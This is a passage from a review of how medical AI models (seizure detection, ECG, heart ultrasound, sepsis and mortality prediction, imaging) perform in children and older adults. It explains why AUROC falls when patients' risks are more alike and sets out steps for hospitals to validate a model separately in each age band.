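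The study doesn't isolate the effect of age. The children and adults came from different hospitals, with different staff marking the seizures, and a change of hospital alone can lower a model's score just as much. In the team's tests, a model trained on recordings from Temple University Hospital scored 24 points lower on Stanford's patients than Stanford's own model did. The test sets were also small, with about 250 clips each, so the 4-point loss could be due to chance, though the 26-point loss is too large for that.

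Saab and colleagues required all 19 standard electrodes, which excluded premature infants and others whose heads were too small to fit them. Their results therefore don't cover the patients whose brain rhythms differ most from adults'. Newer networks trained on more varied recordings may transfer better than theirs did.

### ECG models for heart failure

An adult-trained ECG model can detect a severely weakened heart in children, but it is much less reliable for milder or less obvious disease. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) describes a model trained on more than a million ECGs from adults at a North Carolina health system. The model screens for three conditions, two of which are defined by ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. Researchers tested it on adults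 and children in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Condition | AUROC in adults | AUROC in children | ECGs from affected children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 60 |
| Ejection fraction of 40% to 49% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 45 |
| Heart failure with a normal ejection fraction | 0.73 | 0.64 | 37 |

The result for the first condition is encouraging and makes some medical sense, because a badly weakened heart may disturb the ECG in similar ways at any age. But the affected children averaged 12.8 years old, and the healthy ones 8.7. ECGs change so much during childhood that part of the model's score could have come from distinguishing older children from younger ones.

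The number of affected children may also be smaller than the table suggests. Of the 60 ECGs with the lowest ejection fractions, 88% were from boys and 12% from Black children. In the next group, 18% were from boys and 93% from Black children. These opposite patterns are very unlikely in two groups of unrelated patients, so a few children probably supplied many of the ECGs. If so, the published confidence intervals, such as 0.96 to 0.99 for the first condition, are too narrow.

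For comparison, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography* describes a model that Mayourian and colleagues trained on 92,377 ECGs from children. Its AUROC for a poorly functioning left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, was above 0.92. This score isn't directly comparable with the adult model's because the patients and definitions differed. On the two harder conditions, the full adult model's scores dropped more than those of a version that used only one of the 12 standard ECG leads. The single-lead version's score rose from 0.75 to 0.77 for one condition and fell from 0.74 to 0.67 for the other.

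### Heart ultrasound

Researchers have tested several models that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. They usually report the average error in percentage points. If a child's true ejection fraction is 60% and the model estimates 55%, the error is 5 points.

Early results were poor. In *Retraining an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Calculate Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, Zuercher, Ufkes and colleagues (2022) tested EchoNet-Dynamic, a Stanford model trained on adults, on scans from 40 children. Its ejection fraction estimates were off by an average of 8.39 points. After they fine-tuned the model on other children's scans, the average error fell to 4.47 points.

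In *Video-Based Deep Learning for Automated Assessment of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (2023), Reddy, Lopez and colleagues fine-tuned the same adult model on a much larger collection of 4,467 examinations from 1,958 children. The resulting model, EchoNet-Peds, had an average error of 3.66 points with two views of the heart and 4.15 with one. It was significantly more accurate than the original adult model on the same children, in every age group.

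Part of the adult model's error may come from differences in how clinicians measure ejection fraction. The adult model was trained on values that clinicians had calculated by dividing the heart chamber into a stack of disks. Reddy and colleagues used a formula based on the chamber's area and length, which pediatric cardiologists often prefer. Even a model that outlined a child's heart perfectly could therefore disagree with the reference value.

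EchoNet-Peds was least accurate in infants, with an average error of 4.99 points under age 1 and 3.42 at ages 1 to 11. Reddy and colleagues describe its accuracy in infants as particularly high, but they rely on R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. The infants' ejection fractions varied almost twice as much as those of older children, which raises R² even when individual errors are larger. Only 211 of the examinations came from infants. The dataset also excluded children with congenital heart disease, so these results don't apply to many of the children who need heart ultrasound most.

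The newest adult-trained models do much better. In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models on Stanford's adult and child collections. They kept each model fixed and trained only a small add-on network to estimate ejection fraction, first on adults and then on children. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Adults | Children, add-on trained on adults | Children, add-on trained on children |
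|---|---|---|---|
| EchoJEPA-G | 3.97 | 4.32 | 3.88 |
| EchoPrime | 4.87 | 5.10 | 4.53 |
| PanEcho | 5.10 | 5.66 | 5.34 |
| EchoJEPA-L | 5.76 | 6.31 | 5.12 |
| EchoMAE-L | 8.52 | 6.79 | 6.75 |

The first four models were only 0.2 to 0.6 points worse on children than on adults. EchoJEPA-G had no training on children, yet it came close to the 4.15 points that EchoNet-Peds achieved from a single view. It was trained on 18 million videos, compared with about 10,000 for EchoNet-Dynamic, and this variety may explain why it works better on small hearts. However, Zuercher's 40 children came from a different hospital, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference.

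EchoMAE-L's smaller error in children is not evidence that it transfers well, because most of the children had similar, normal ejection fractions. If the values followed a bell curve, always predicting the average would be off by about 8 points, only slightly more than EchoMAE-L.

Adult models may transfer less well to tasks other than estimating ejection fraction, which is a single number. Cheng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built *EchoDino* from a model pretrained on everyday images, which they trained further on 1.7 million ultrasound videos from Texas Children's Hospital. They compared it with PanEcho and EchoPrime, with all three fixed except for a small final layer. When asked which of 52 views an image of a child's scan showed, EchoDino was correct 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.9% for PanEcho and 27.4% for EchoPrime. The test favored EchoDino because the images came from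 the same hospital as its training videos. EchoPrime was also at a disadvantage because it was built for videos and the test used single images.

Outlining the left ventricle is a fairer test, because the scans came from Stanford. EchoDino's Dice score was 0.903 in children and 0.910 in adults, compared with 0.860 and 0.887 for PanEcho. EchoDino did better even on adults, although all of its ultrasound training data came from children. A likely reason is that children's hearts range from newborn to nearly adult size, so a large collection of children's scans covers much of the variation found in adults, but adult scans don't cover the range found in children.

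### Why adult sepsis definitions don't fit children

A model trained with a poor definition of sepsis will perform poorly, even if its training data include children. The 1992 definition labels too many children as septic. Its successor for adults, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure and can miss sick children. Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues cite a study in a pediatric intensive care unit where Sepsis-3 identified fewer than half of the children with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Children can often maintain their blood pressure until they are close to collapse, so low blood pressure is a late sign.

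In 2005, experts adapted the earlier adult definition by setting separate limits for each age group. According to Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues, the adapted definition was complex and labor-intensive, and it often disagreed with doctors' bedside diagnoses.

In 2024, an international task force replaced it with the Phoenix criteria, which it developed from more than 3 million hospital visits by children. A child with a suspected infection has sepsis if they score at least 2 points for problems with the lungs, circulation, blood clotting or brain. Fever and a fast pulse no longer count. A mean blood pressure below 70 mm Hg earns a point in the standard adult score, but the Phoenix limits depend on age, so a newborn gets a point at 30 or below and a teenager at 51 or below. The criteria don't apply to premature babies or to newborns who are still in the hospital after birth.

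The change makes older and newer models hard to compare. A model trained on the 2005 definition learned to predict a broader and often milder condition, so its AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would find children who meet the Phoenix criteria. The Phoenix criteria also identify children whose organs are already failing, and doctors would like a warning before then.

### Sepsis models trained on children

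In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) built models to give that warning, using emergency visits to five US health systems by children aged 2 months to 17 years. The models use data from the first four hours of care to predict whether a child will meet the Phoenix criteria, or die with a suspected infection, within 48 hours of arrival. The team excluded children who already had sepsis in those first hours because they wanted to find cases that doctors might not yet suspect.

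The team trained the models on 1.6 million visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on 719,298 visits from 2021 and 2022. The AUROC was 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.94 for gradient tree boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Important inputs included chronic illness, the nurse's rating of urgency and vital signs adjusted for age. The adjusted heart rate reflects how unusual the reading is for a child of that age, which avoids the problem with the adult limit of 90.

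Despite a high AUROC, the better model raised many false alarms. PECARN, the pediatric emergency research network whose hospitals supplied the data, reports that at 90% sensitivity the model had a specificity of 80.7% and raised 59 alerts for every child who developed sepsis. Only 0.37% of the children in the test developed sepsis. In 10,000 such visits, the model would flag 33 of the roughly 37 children who would develop sepsis, along with about 1,900 who would not.

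An alert that is wrong 58 times out of 59 can't justify giving antibiotics automatically, but it could justify rechecking a child's vital signs before discharge, which takes little effort. PECARN recommends this kind of use and calls for trials before hospitals adopt the models. The test used data from later years at the same health systems, so it was not an external validation, and it excluded infants under 2 months.

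An earlier model by Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues had an even higher AUROC of 0.99 for severe sepsis, but that figure is probably too high. One input was whether the child had received intravenous drugs in the previous six months. Of 568 children with non-severe sepsis, 567 had, even though 104 were new patients with no earlier records. The input most likely included drugs given during the visit itself, in which case the model was using the treatment for sepsis to predict sepsis. The data also came from a single hospital, and the team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

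Even a model trained on children may not work as well as advertised at another hospital. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an independent test of one such model at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the clinicians met to decide whether to treat for sepsis. The researchers evaluated the model at the threshold used in practice and accounted for the timing of alerts, because an alert is of little help once doctors have recognized sepsis. By these measures, the model performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported.

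The alert may still have helped. The researchers compared 741 sepsis cases before its introduction with 1,114 afterward:

- The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result (95% confidence interval from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower).
- Children received their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner (1.5 to 31.8 minutes).
- Deaths within 30 days fell from 45 of 741 (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), which could be chance.

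A before-and-after comparison can't show that the alert caused these changes. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the extra cases were milder, the death rate would have fallen even without better care. A hospital considering such a product would learn more from a trial run on its own patients, with the alerts hidden from staff, than from the vendor's accuracy figures.

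None of these studies ran an adult-trained sepsis model on children. The age norms give good reason to expect poor performance, but they can't be used to estimate how poor.

### Do children's medical histories follow different patterns?

Neeley and colleagues argue that an adult-trained model would also misread a child's diagnostic history, even if it used no vital signs or lab results. Much of a child's record can consist of checkups and vaccinations, which don't indicate illness, but a model trained on adults may have learned to associate frequent visits with poor health.

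Their own model, TEDDY, was trained on about 73 million diagnoses from Texas Children's Hospital, in patients up to age 25. It uses a patient's past diagnoses, each tagged with the patient's age in days, to estimate which new diagnoses will come next. TEDDY makes its predictions at the start of each visit, before it receives any of that day's diagnoses. Hospital records give only the date of a diagnosis, so a model that predicts a visit's diagnoses one by one could use an asthma diagnosis to "predict" a pneumonia diagnosis recorded at the same time.

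Across 797 conditions, TEDDY's median AUROC was 0.72. Four other types of model, trained on the same records, had medians between 0.50 and 0.63. The team also gave the histories to Gemma-3-4b, a general-purpose language model about 2,000 times as large as TEDDY. It scored 0.63 for asthma, compared with TEDDY's 0.79, and close to chance for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), compared with TEDDY's 0.85.

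These results show that children's records contain useful patterns, but not that the patterns differ from those in adults' records. The four rival models were trained on the same children, so TEDDY's lead over them comes from its design. Gemma had no specific training on diagnostic histories, adults' or children's, so it would probably have done poorly on patients of any age. A more direct test would be to run an adult-trained model such as Delphi-2M on the same children, which Neeley and colleagues did not do.

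TEDDY performed about equally well in five age bands from infancy to late adolescence. This suggests that one model can handle large changes in disease patterns if it trains on every age and receives the patient's exact age. It also raises the possibility that a model trained on children and adults together would do as well as one trained only on children.

The case for children's data is strongest for rare conditions, many of which begin in childhood and would be scarce in adult records. TEDDY did at least as well on the 225 rarest conditions as on the others, and for 202 of those 225 the whole 95% confidence interval was above chance. Some of this performance may reflect doctors' suspicions rather than early signs of disease. A child with an undiagnosed genetic disorder often sees several specialists first, and each visit adds a related diagnosis to the record. TEDDY's median AUROC was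 0.76 in the month before a diagnosis but only 0.60 when the diagnosis was more than two years away and such visits were less likely to have begun.

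## How models perform in older adults

Many models perform worse on older adults than on younger ones, even though hospital data usually include plenty of older adults. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect rather than a fault in the model. A lower AUROC in older patients is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model's estimates of their risk are wrong.

### Where accuracy falls with age

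Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, built a model that uses the first six hours of a patient's intensive-care data to predict death in the hospital within 30 days. They trained and tested it on adults in MIMIC-IV, a database of Boston hospital records. Its AUROC was 0.897 across all 9,806 test patients but fell steadily with patients' age.

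| Age | Patients | Died within 30 days | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.955 (0.942–0.968) |
| 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.901 (0.881–0.918) |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.878 (0.860–0.895) |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) |

Among patients aged 80 and over, the model gave the survivor a higher risk score in about 15% of random pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, compared with less than 5% at ages 18 to 49. The two groups' confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

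Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, found a similar drop with a model that updates its estimate hourly. They used 176,344 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and a second US database, eICU. For death within the next 24 hours, the AUROC in eICU was 0.904 under age 65 and 0.837 at 65 and over. Their other three comparisons showed gaps of 0.030 to 0.035. The team excluded patients over 80 because there were fewer of them. That reason is weak for MIMIC-IV, since Ismukhamedova's test set, a 15% sample of patients from the same database, had 1,840 people aged 80 or over.

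Models that read chest X-rays can also do worse on the oldest patients. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine teams' entries in a competition to grade COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 24, measuring how closely each model agreed with radiologists on X-rays from 814 patients. Eight of the nine models agreed less well at ages 75 to 84, at 85 and over, or both, than at 50 to 64, while the winning model showed no significant difference. When the researchers used the scores to classify patients as having moderate or severe disease or not, the models tended to raise more false alarms in patients over 75. Five of the nine also missed more disease at 85 and over.

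The eight-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 89 patients were aged 75 to 84 and 33 were 85 or over, and all nine models were tested on the same X-rays, so a few unusual patients could have lowered several models' scores. Drukker and colleagues also made 108 comparisons of agreement without correcting for multiple testing. They found 15 significant differences, about five of which would be expected by chance.

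Several ECG models show the same decline. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, which screens for problems such as faulty valves and weak pumping, on ECGs from 45,878 adults in Boston. They compared its output with later ultrasound scans.

| Age | Patients with structural heart disease | AUROC |
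|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 31.7% | 0.773 |
| 65–79 | 50.9% | 0.751 |
| 80 and over | 69.5% | 0.732 |
| All ages | 47.2% | 0.790 |

The overall AUROC of 0.790 is higher than the AUROC for any age group because scoring older people above younger ones also raises it. Hospital staff who see only the overall figure would overestimate how well the model separates patients of similar age.

In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, a model for detecting a weakly pumping heart had an AUROC of 0.940 in patients under 65 and 0.884 in those 65 and over. *Time-Dependent ECG-AI Prediction of Fatal Coronary Heart Disease* reports 0.96 at ages 18 to 29 and 0.87 at 60 to 69.

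The problem also affects risk formulas that predate today's models. In *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (2022), Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues tested two established formulas on large sets of health records. CHARGE-AF estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. In the records of 4.75 million people, its concordance index, which is similar to AUROC, fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at 85 to 90. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. In the version for white women, the index fell from 0.66 at ages 40 to 49 to 0.58 at 70 to 79.

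### Where older adults fare as well or better

Some models rank older patients about as well as younger ones. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used information from the first two hours of an emergency visit to predict hospital admission. In 77,481 test visits, the AUROC was 0.809 for patients 65 and over and 0.815 for those under 65. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* tested an ECG model for a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood. The model's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 across all subgroups, including those defined by age.

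In breast screening, by contrast, AI systems can perform better on older women. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on Swedish mammograms, and all three did significantly better on women over 70 than on women aged 40 to 49. Breast density is the likely reason, because dense tissue can hide a tumor and all three systems performed worst on the densest breasts. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, a study of 49,948 British women, found very dense breasts in 12.4% of those aged 60 or under and 5.6% of those over 60.

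*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that an AI system generally had higher sensitivity than the first human reader of each mammogram, particularly in women over 65. Old age therefore doesn't lower accuracy in every task, and it can make an image easier to read.

### Four possible explanations

Where accuracy does fall, there are four main explanations. They can operate together, but each would leave a different sign.

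| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few very old patients in the training data | Accuracy falls at the ages where training patients are scarce, and recovers when developers add more |
| Harder cases | Doctors and other models also do worse on the same patients, and more training data helps little |
| Less reliable labels | The drop shrinks when several experts or a better test provide the correct answers |
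| A narrower spread of risk | Predicted risks still match outcomes, and the AUROC is as high as the spread of those risks allows |

The explanation that models were trained on too few very old patients does not fit the intensive-care results. Ismukhamedova and colleagues divided their patients at random, so about 8,600 of the 45,756 in the training set were probably 80 or over. That is close to the roughly 9,200 aged 18 to 49, for whom the AUROC was 0.10 higher. The explanation also does not fit EchoNext-Mini well, because about a quarter of the patients in its original dataset were 75 or older.

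Scarce training data is a more plausible explanation in the X-ray competition, whose organizers provided training images from only 1,198 patients. It is also plausible for models built on data with an upper age limit, such as UK Biobank.

**Harder cases.** Zheng and colleagues suggest that older patients are harder to predict because their conditions are more complex, but they did not test this. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) provides more specific evidence from nursing homes. It evaluates models that predict whether a person needs help with each of nine everyday activities, such as bathing, eating and walking. The developers had trained the models on US veterans with an average age of 72, and Ngana's team tested them on 843,836 nursing-home patients with an average age of 80. The table gives the average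 AUROC across the nine activities for the models that also use an earlier assessment of the patient.

| Prediction | Under 60 | 65–69 | 75–79 | 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current need for help | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| Need for help in 12 months | 0.808 | 0.762 | 0.738 | 0.717 |

The models recognized a current need for help almost equally well at every age, so neither poor records nor a lack of very old patients in training is a likely cause. The large drop appeared only in the forecasts. A fall or an infection can change an 80-year-old's abilities within days, and no earlier record would predict it. But the same pattern could appear if risk varies less among residents over 80, with most having a similarly high chance of needing help in a year. Comparing the models' forecasts with those of nurses or doctors for the same residents would help show whether people can predict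 these cases any better.

A model can score badly because the labels used to train or test it are wrong, and labels may be less reliable for older adults. In an older person's chest X-ray, for example, signs of long-standing heart or lung disease may look like pneumonia, and experts may disagree about them. The X-ray competition used three readings of each test image but only one of each training image. If single readings are less reliable for older patients, the models were trained on less accurate labels at those ages. Drukker and colleagues do not report how often the experts disagreed at each age, so this explanation is a guess.

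The way researchers label missing data can change a model's measured performance. Otabor's team treated a blank field in an ultrasound report as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. When they counted only patients whose field was filled in, the AUROC for a leaking aortic valve fell from 0.730 to 0.634, about as much as the whole drop with age in Ismukhamedova's model. Age didn't cause this change, but a similar problem could distort a comparison between age groups if doctors fill in more fields for older patients.

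Death can also make labels misleading. Someone who dies of cancer at 88 never develops the atrial fibrillation that a formula predicted for age 90. Kartoun's team couldn't account for this problem, which matters most in the oldest group, because their largest dataset had no dates of death. By contrast, labels are unlikely to have caused the intensive-care models' drop in performance, because hospitals record deaths reliably.

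Labels also limit what the good emergency department results show. Şakiroğlu and Çolak's model predicts what doctors did, which may differ from what patients needed. For example, doctors might admit an 85-year-old with a mild illness because nobody at home can help. A model that learns this pattern would score well without being any better at recognizing illness.

### How a narrower spread of risk lowers AUROC

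A model could have a lower AUROC in older adults than in younger ones even if it estimated every person's risk correctly in both groups. AUROC measures how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't, which is easier when patients' risks differ widely. Adults under 50 in intensive care range from people recovering from routine surgery to people with failing organs. Few patients over 80 have a very low risk of dying, so those who die look more like those who survive.

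Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, analyzed how AUROC depends on the spread of a predictor as well as on its effect. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* gives a simple approximation:

AUROC ≈ Φ(σ/√2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the patients' log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The formula assumes a perfectly calibrated model, log-odds that follow a bell curve, and a rare outcome. It follows in four steps:

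1. Because the outcome is rare, nearly all patients are free of it. Their log-odds therefore follow almost the same bell curve as the whole group, with standard deviation σ.
2. Patients with higher log-odds are more likely to have the outcome. For a rare outcome, this shifts the bell curve of affected patients upward by σ² without changing its width.
3. The difference between a random affected patient and a random unaffected one therefore has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2.
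4. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(σ²/(σ√2)), or Φ(σ/√2).

The table shows the result for several spreads. The middle column compares a patient whose log-odds are one standard deviation above average with a patient one standard deviation below.

| Spread of log-odds (σ) | Ratio of the two patients' odds | AUROC of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
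| 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 55 | 0.92 |

If the spread of a model's scores is 1.5 in younger adults and 1.0 in older adults, the AUROC is 0.86 in the younger group and 0.76 in the older group, even though every predicted risk is correct. In a simulation in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, the AUROC also fell as the spread narrowed, but only from 0.795 to 0.770.

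The formula is less accurate for common outcomes. With a spread of 1.5 and half of the patients affected, even a perfect model would have an AUROC of about 0.81, rather than the 0.86 that the formula gives. Many conditions become common in old age, which is another reason to expect lower AUROCs in older adults.

The formula gives a spread of about 2.4 for Ismukhamedova's model at ages 18 to 49 and 1.5 at 80 and over. The narrower spread could account for the whole drop if the predicted risks were correct. The average predicted risk at 80 and over was within 0.4 percentage points of the actual death rate, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. When the team ran its models on other hospitals' data, average errors were small, but predicted risks were up to 17 percentage points too high in the highest-risk tenth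 of patients.

A better check is the calibration slope, which shows whether differences in predicted risk are the right size. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model exaggerates the differences between patients. For EchoNext-Mini, the slope was 0.91 under age 65 and 0.79 at 80 and over. If the model gives one 85-year-old 10 times the odds of another, the true ratio is closer to 6. Otabor and colleagues think the mix of patients more likely explains the lower AUROC, but the slope shows that the model itself is also moderately miscalibrated in the oldest group.

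The slopes for CHARGE-AF look much worse, falling from 1.22 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.42 at ages 85 to 90, but they may not measure calibration alone. Kartoun and colleagues also report that each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the risk by 3.395 in the younger group and 1.526 in the older. The natural logarithms of these figures match the slopes almost exactly, which suggests that the team rescaled the score to the same spread in each age group before calculating the slopes. If so, a narrower original spread would lower the slope even if the formula were perfectly calibrated.

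Developers can test whether the spread of predicted risk explains a model's AUROC in older adults. They assume each older patient's predicted risk is correct, simulate outcomes from those risks many times, and calculate the average AUROC. If the AUROC on the real outcomes is about the same, the spread explains it. If it is clearly lower, the model has another problem in that group.

### What this means for older patients

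A model with a lower AUROC is less useful even if nothing is wrong with it. A hospital will generally have to accept more missed illness, more false alarms or both, whatever operating point it chooses. An accurate estimate that two 85-year-olds each have a 20% risk of dying also does little to help a nurse decide which of them to see first.

Equal AUROCs don't guarantee equal errors either. Şakiroğlu and Çolak used one operating point for everyone. The table applies their results to 1,000 visits in each age group.

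| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors admitted | 315 | 562 |
| Admitted patients the model missed | 80 (25.3%) | 75 (13.4%) |
| Patients who went home | 685 | 438 |
| False alarms among them | 217 (31.6%) | 192 (43.8%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 52% | 72% |

Among patients well enough to go home, the model gave false alarms more often for older patients than for younger ones, but its flags were also more often correct in older patients. Both differences are largely due to the higher admission rate among older people. With a separate threshold for each age group, the false-alarm rate in older patients would fall to 36.4%, but the model would miss 18.1% of the older patients whom doctors admitted. Whether separate thresholds are better depends on what the hospital does with a flag.

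An operating point chosen for one age group can cause harm in another. Schurz and colleagues set the three mammography systems' operating points using women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to the whole screening population. Cancer detection rose by 19% to 36%, but the false-positive rate rose by 130% to 232%. Operating points set using women aged 70 to 74 reduced false positives by 11% to 26% and cancer detection by 2% to 9%.

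Models can also use age as a proxy for frailty. In Ismukhamedova's structured-data model, age had nearly three times the influence of the next strongest input, which measured how well the patient could move in response to instructions or pain. None of the 12 strongest inputs measured frailty. Such a model may give a fit 85-year-old a higher risk than a frail 70-year-old with similar readings.

For example, suppose half of a hospital's 85-year-old patients are frail and have a 30% risk of death, while the other half are fit and have a 10% risk. A model that uses only age would predict a 20% risk for all of them. It would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but each patient's predicted risk would be off by 10 percentage points, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Adding frailty would raise the AUROC to about 0.66. A narrow spread of predicted risk can therefore mean either that the patients have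 similar risks or that the model lacks the information that distinguishes them.

The mistake matters most when a risk estimate influences treatment. Doctors might withhold intensive treatment from the fit patient because the estimate is too high, or put the frail patient through a burdensome operation because it is too low. Heavy reliance on age can also make a model less reliable at a new hospital. *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* compared a conventional model with a deep-learning model that read ECGs. The conventional model fell furthest behind on outside patients, which the researchers attribute to its excessive reliance on age.

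Other inputs can provide some of the missing information. In Şakiroğlu and Çolak's model, the number of medications a patient took at home was the fourth strongest input, while age was not among the 12 they list. Admitted patients took a median of nine medications, compared with three for those who went home. A medication count is only a rough sign of chronic illness and doesn't measure frailty, but it can distinguish between two people of the same age.

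## Testing a model in each age group

A hospital that wants to know whether a model works for its infants or its patients over 80 will usually have to test the model itself, because few published studies give results by age. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 67 of the studies (12%) gave results for separate age groups, and 27 of those left out the number of patients in each group, so readers can't judge how much the results could be due to chance. Newer studies were more likely to give the number of patients in each age group, but not clearly more likely to give results by age.

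Regulators' files also rarely give results by age group. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices on the FDA's list. They found information on age subgroups for 117 (13%), but this information may be only the number of patients in each group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a stricter definition and found an assessment of bias by age for 37 of 691 devices (5%). *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age for any of them.

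### The steps of the test

The team should make all of its choices before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could unintentionally make the model look better or worse than it is.

1. Write down what the model will do, for which patients, and how staff will respond to a flag.
2. Choose the age bands from what is known about the body at each age.
3. Choose a reference standard for each band, meaning the method for deciding who really has the disease.
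4. Fix the operating point at the value that staff will use.
5. Decide what result would bar the model from use in a band.
6. Run the model and calculate sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration in each band, with 95% confidence intervals.

The right age bands depend on the data the model uses. A single band for the first two years is too wide for heart rate, which slows quickly after birth. Infants need their own band for chest X-rays because their hearts and thymus glands are relatively large. People over 80 need their own band too, and a hospital with enough patients can divide it by frailty.

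The reference standard may also have to differ between age bands. A test of a sepsis model, for example, could use the Phoenix criteria for children and Sepsis-3 for adults. Anyone who labels scans should know the patient's age, because normal limits depend on it, but should not see the model's output.

The strictest reference standard can distort the sample. According to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Yang's thyroid study included only nodules diagnosed by surgery or biopsy. This makes the labels reliable, but doctors seldom biopsy nodules that look harmless, so the harmless nodules in the study were probably harder to classify than those in an ordinary clinic. This may partly explain the model's low specificity.

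The plan should also cover patients for whom the model gives no result. If the software can't process 10 of 50 infants' scans and the team drops them, the measured sensitivity will apply only to the easier scans.

The operating point will usually be the vendor's default. A team that wants to try a different one for children should choose it using data from one group of children and test it on another.

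A hospital can reject a model because it performs below a minimum in any age group or because its performance differs too much between age groups. Drukker and colleagues used a limit on differences when they compared models for grading COVID-19 pneumonia. They counted a model as biased if its sensitivity in an age group differed by more than 10 percentage points from its sensitivity at ages 50 to 64. Such a limit is useful for studying fairness, but a minimum is better for deciding whether to use a model. With a 10-point limit, a hospital would reject a model that detects 99% of sick adults and 88% of sick children but accept one that detects 60% and 55%. The minimum should reflect the harm of a missed case and how well clinicians do without the model.

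The test should also measure the output that staff will use. In Drukker's study, the winning model's scores agreed with radiologists' about equally well in every demographic group. But when the researchers converted the scores into a yes-or-no answer, sensitivity differed by more than 10 points in three of the 12 groups. The runner-up had no such gaps in sensitivity, although its agreement with radiologists differed significantly in one group. A hospital that needs a yes-or-no flag might therefore prefer the runner-up.

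To assess calibration, the team should compare the number of cases the model predicted with the number that occurred, and check the calibration slope. They should not use AUROC as the deciding measure, since it can fall simply because patients' risks are more alike.

### How an overall score hides a failing band

The table gives invented results for a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. An age band passes if its whole confidence interval is above 80% and fails if the whole interval is below.

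| Age | Patients with pneumonia | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 20 | 8 | 40% (22–61%) | Fails |
| 2–11 | 60 | 51 | 85% (74–92%) | Undecided |
| 12–17 | 70 | 63 | 90% (81–95%) | Passes |
| 18–64 | 500 | 465 | 93% (90–95%) | Passes |
| 65 and over | 350 | 322 | 92% (89–94%) | Passes |
| All ages | 1,000 | 909 | 91% (89–93%) | Passes |

The model misses most of the sick infants, but its overall sensitivity is 91%. Even if it had missed all 20, overall sensitivity would still be 90%. A single result for everyone under 18 would also hide the problem, because the model detects 122 of the 150 sick patients in that group, or 81%, which is just above the minimum.

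Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst result that an overall score can hide:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of patients

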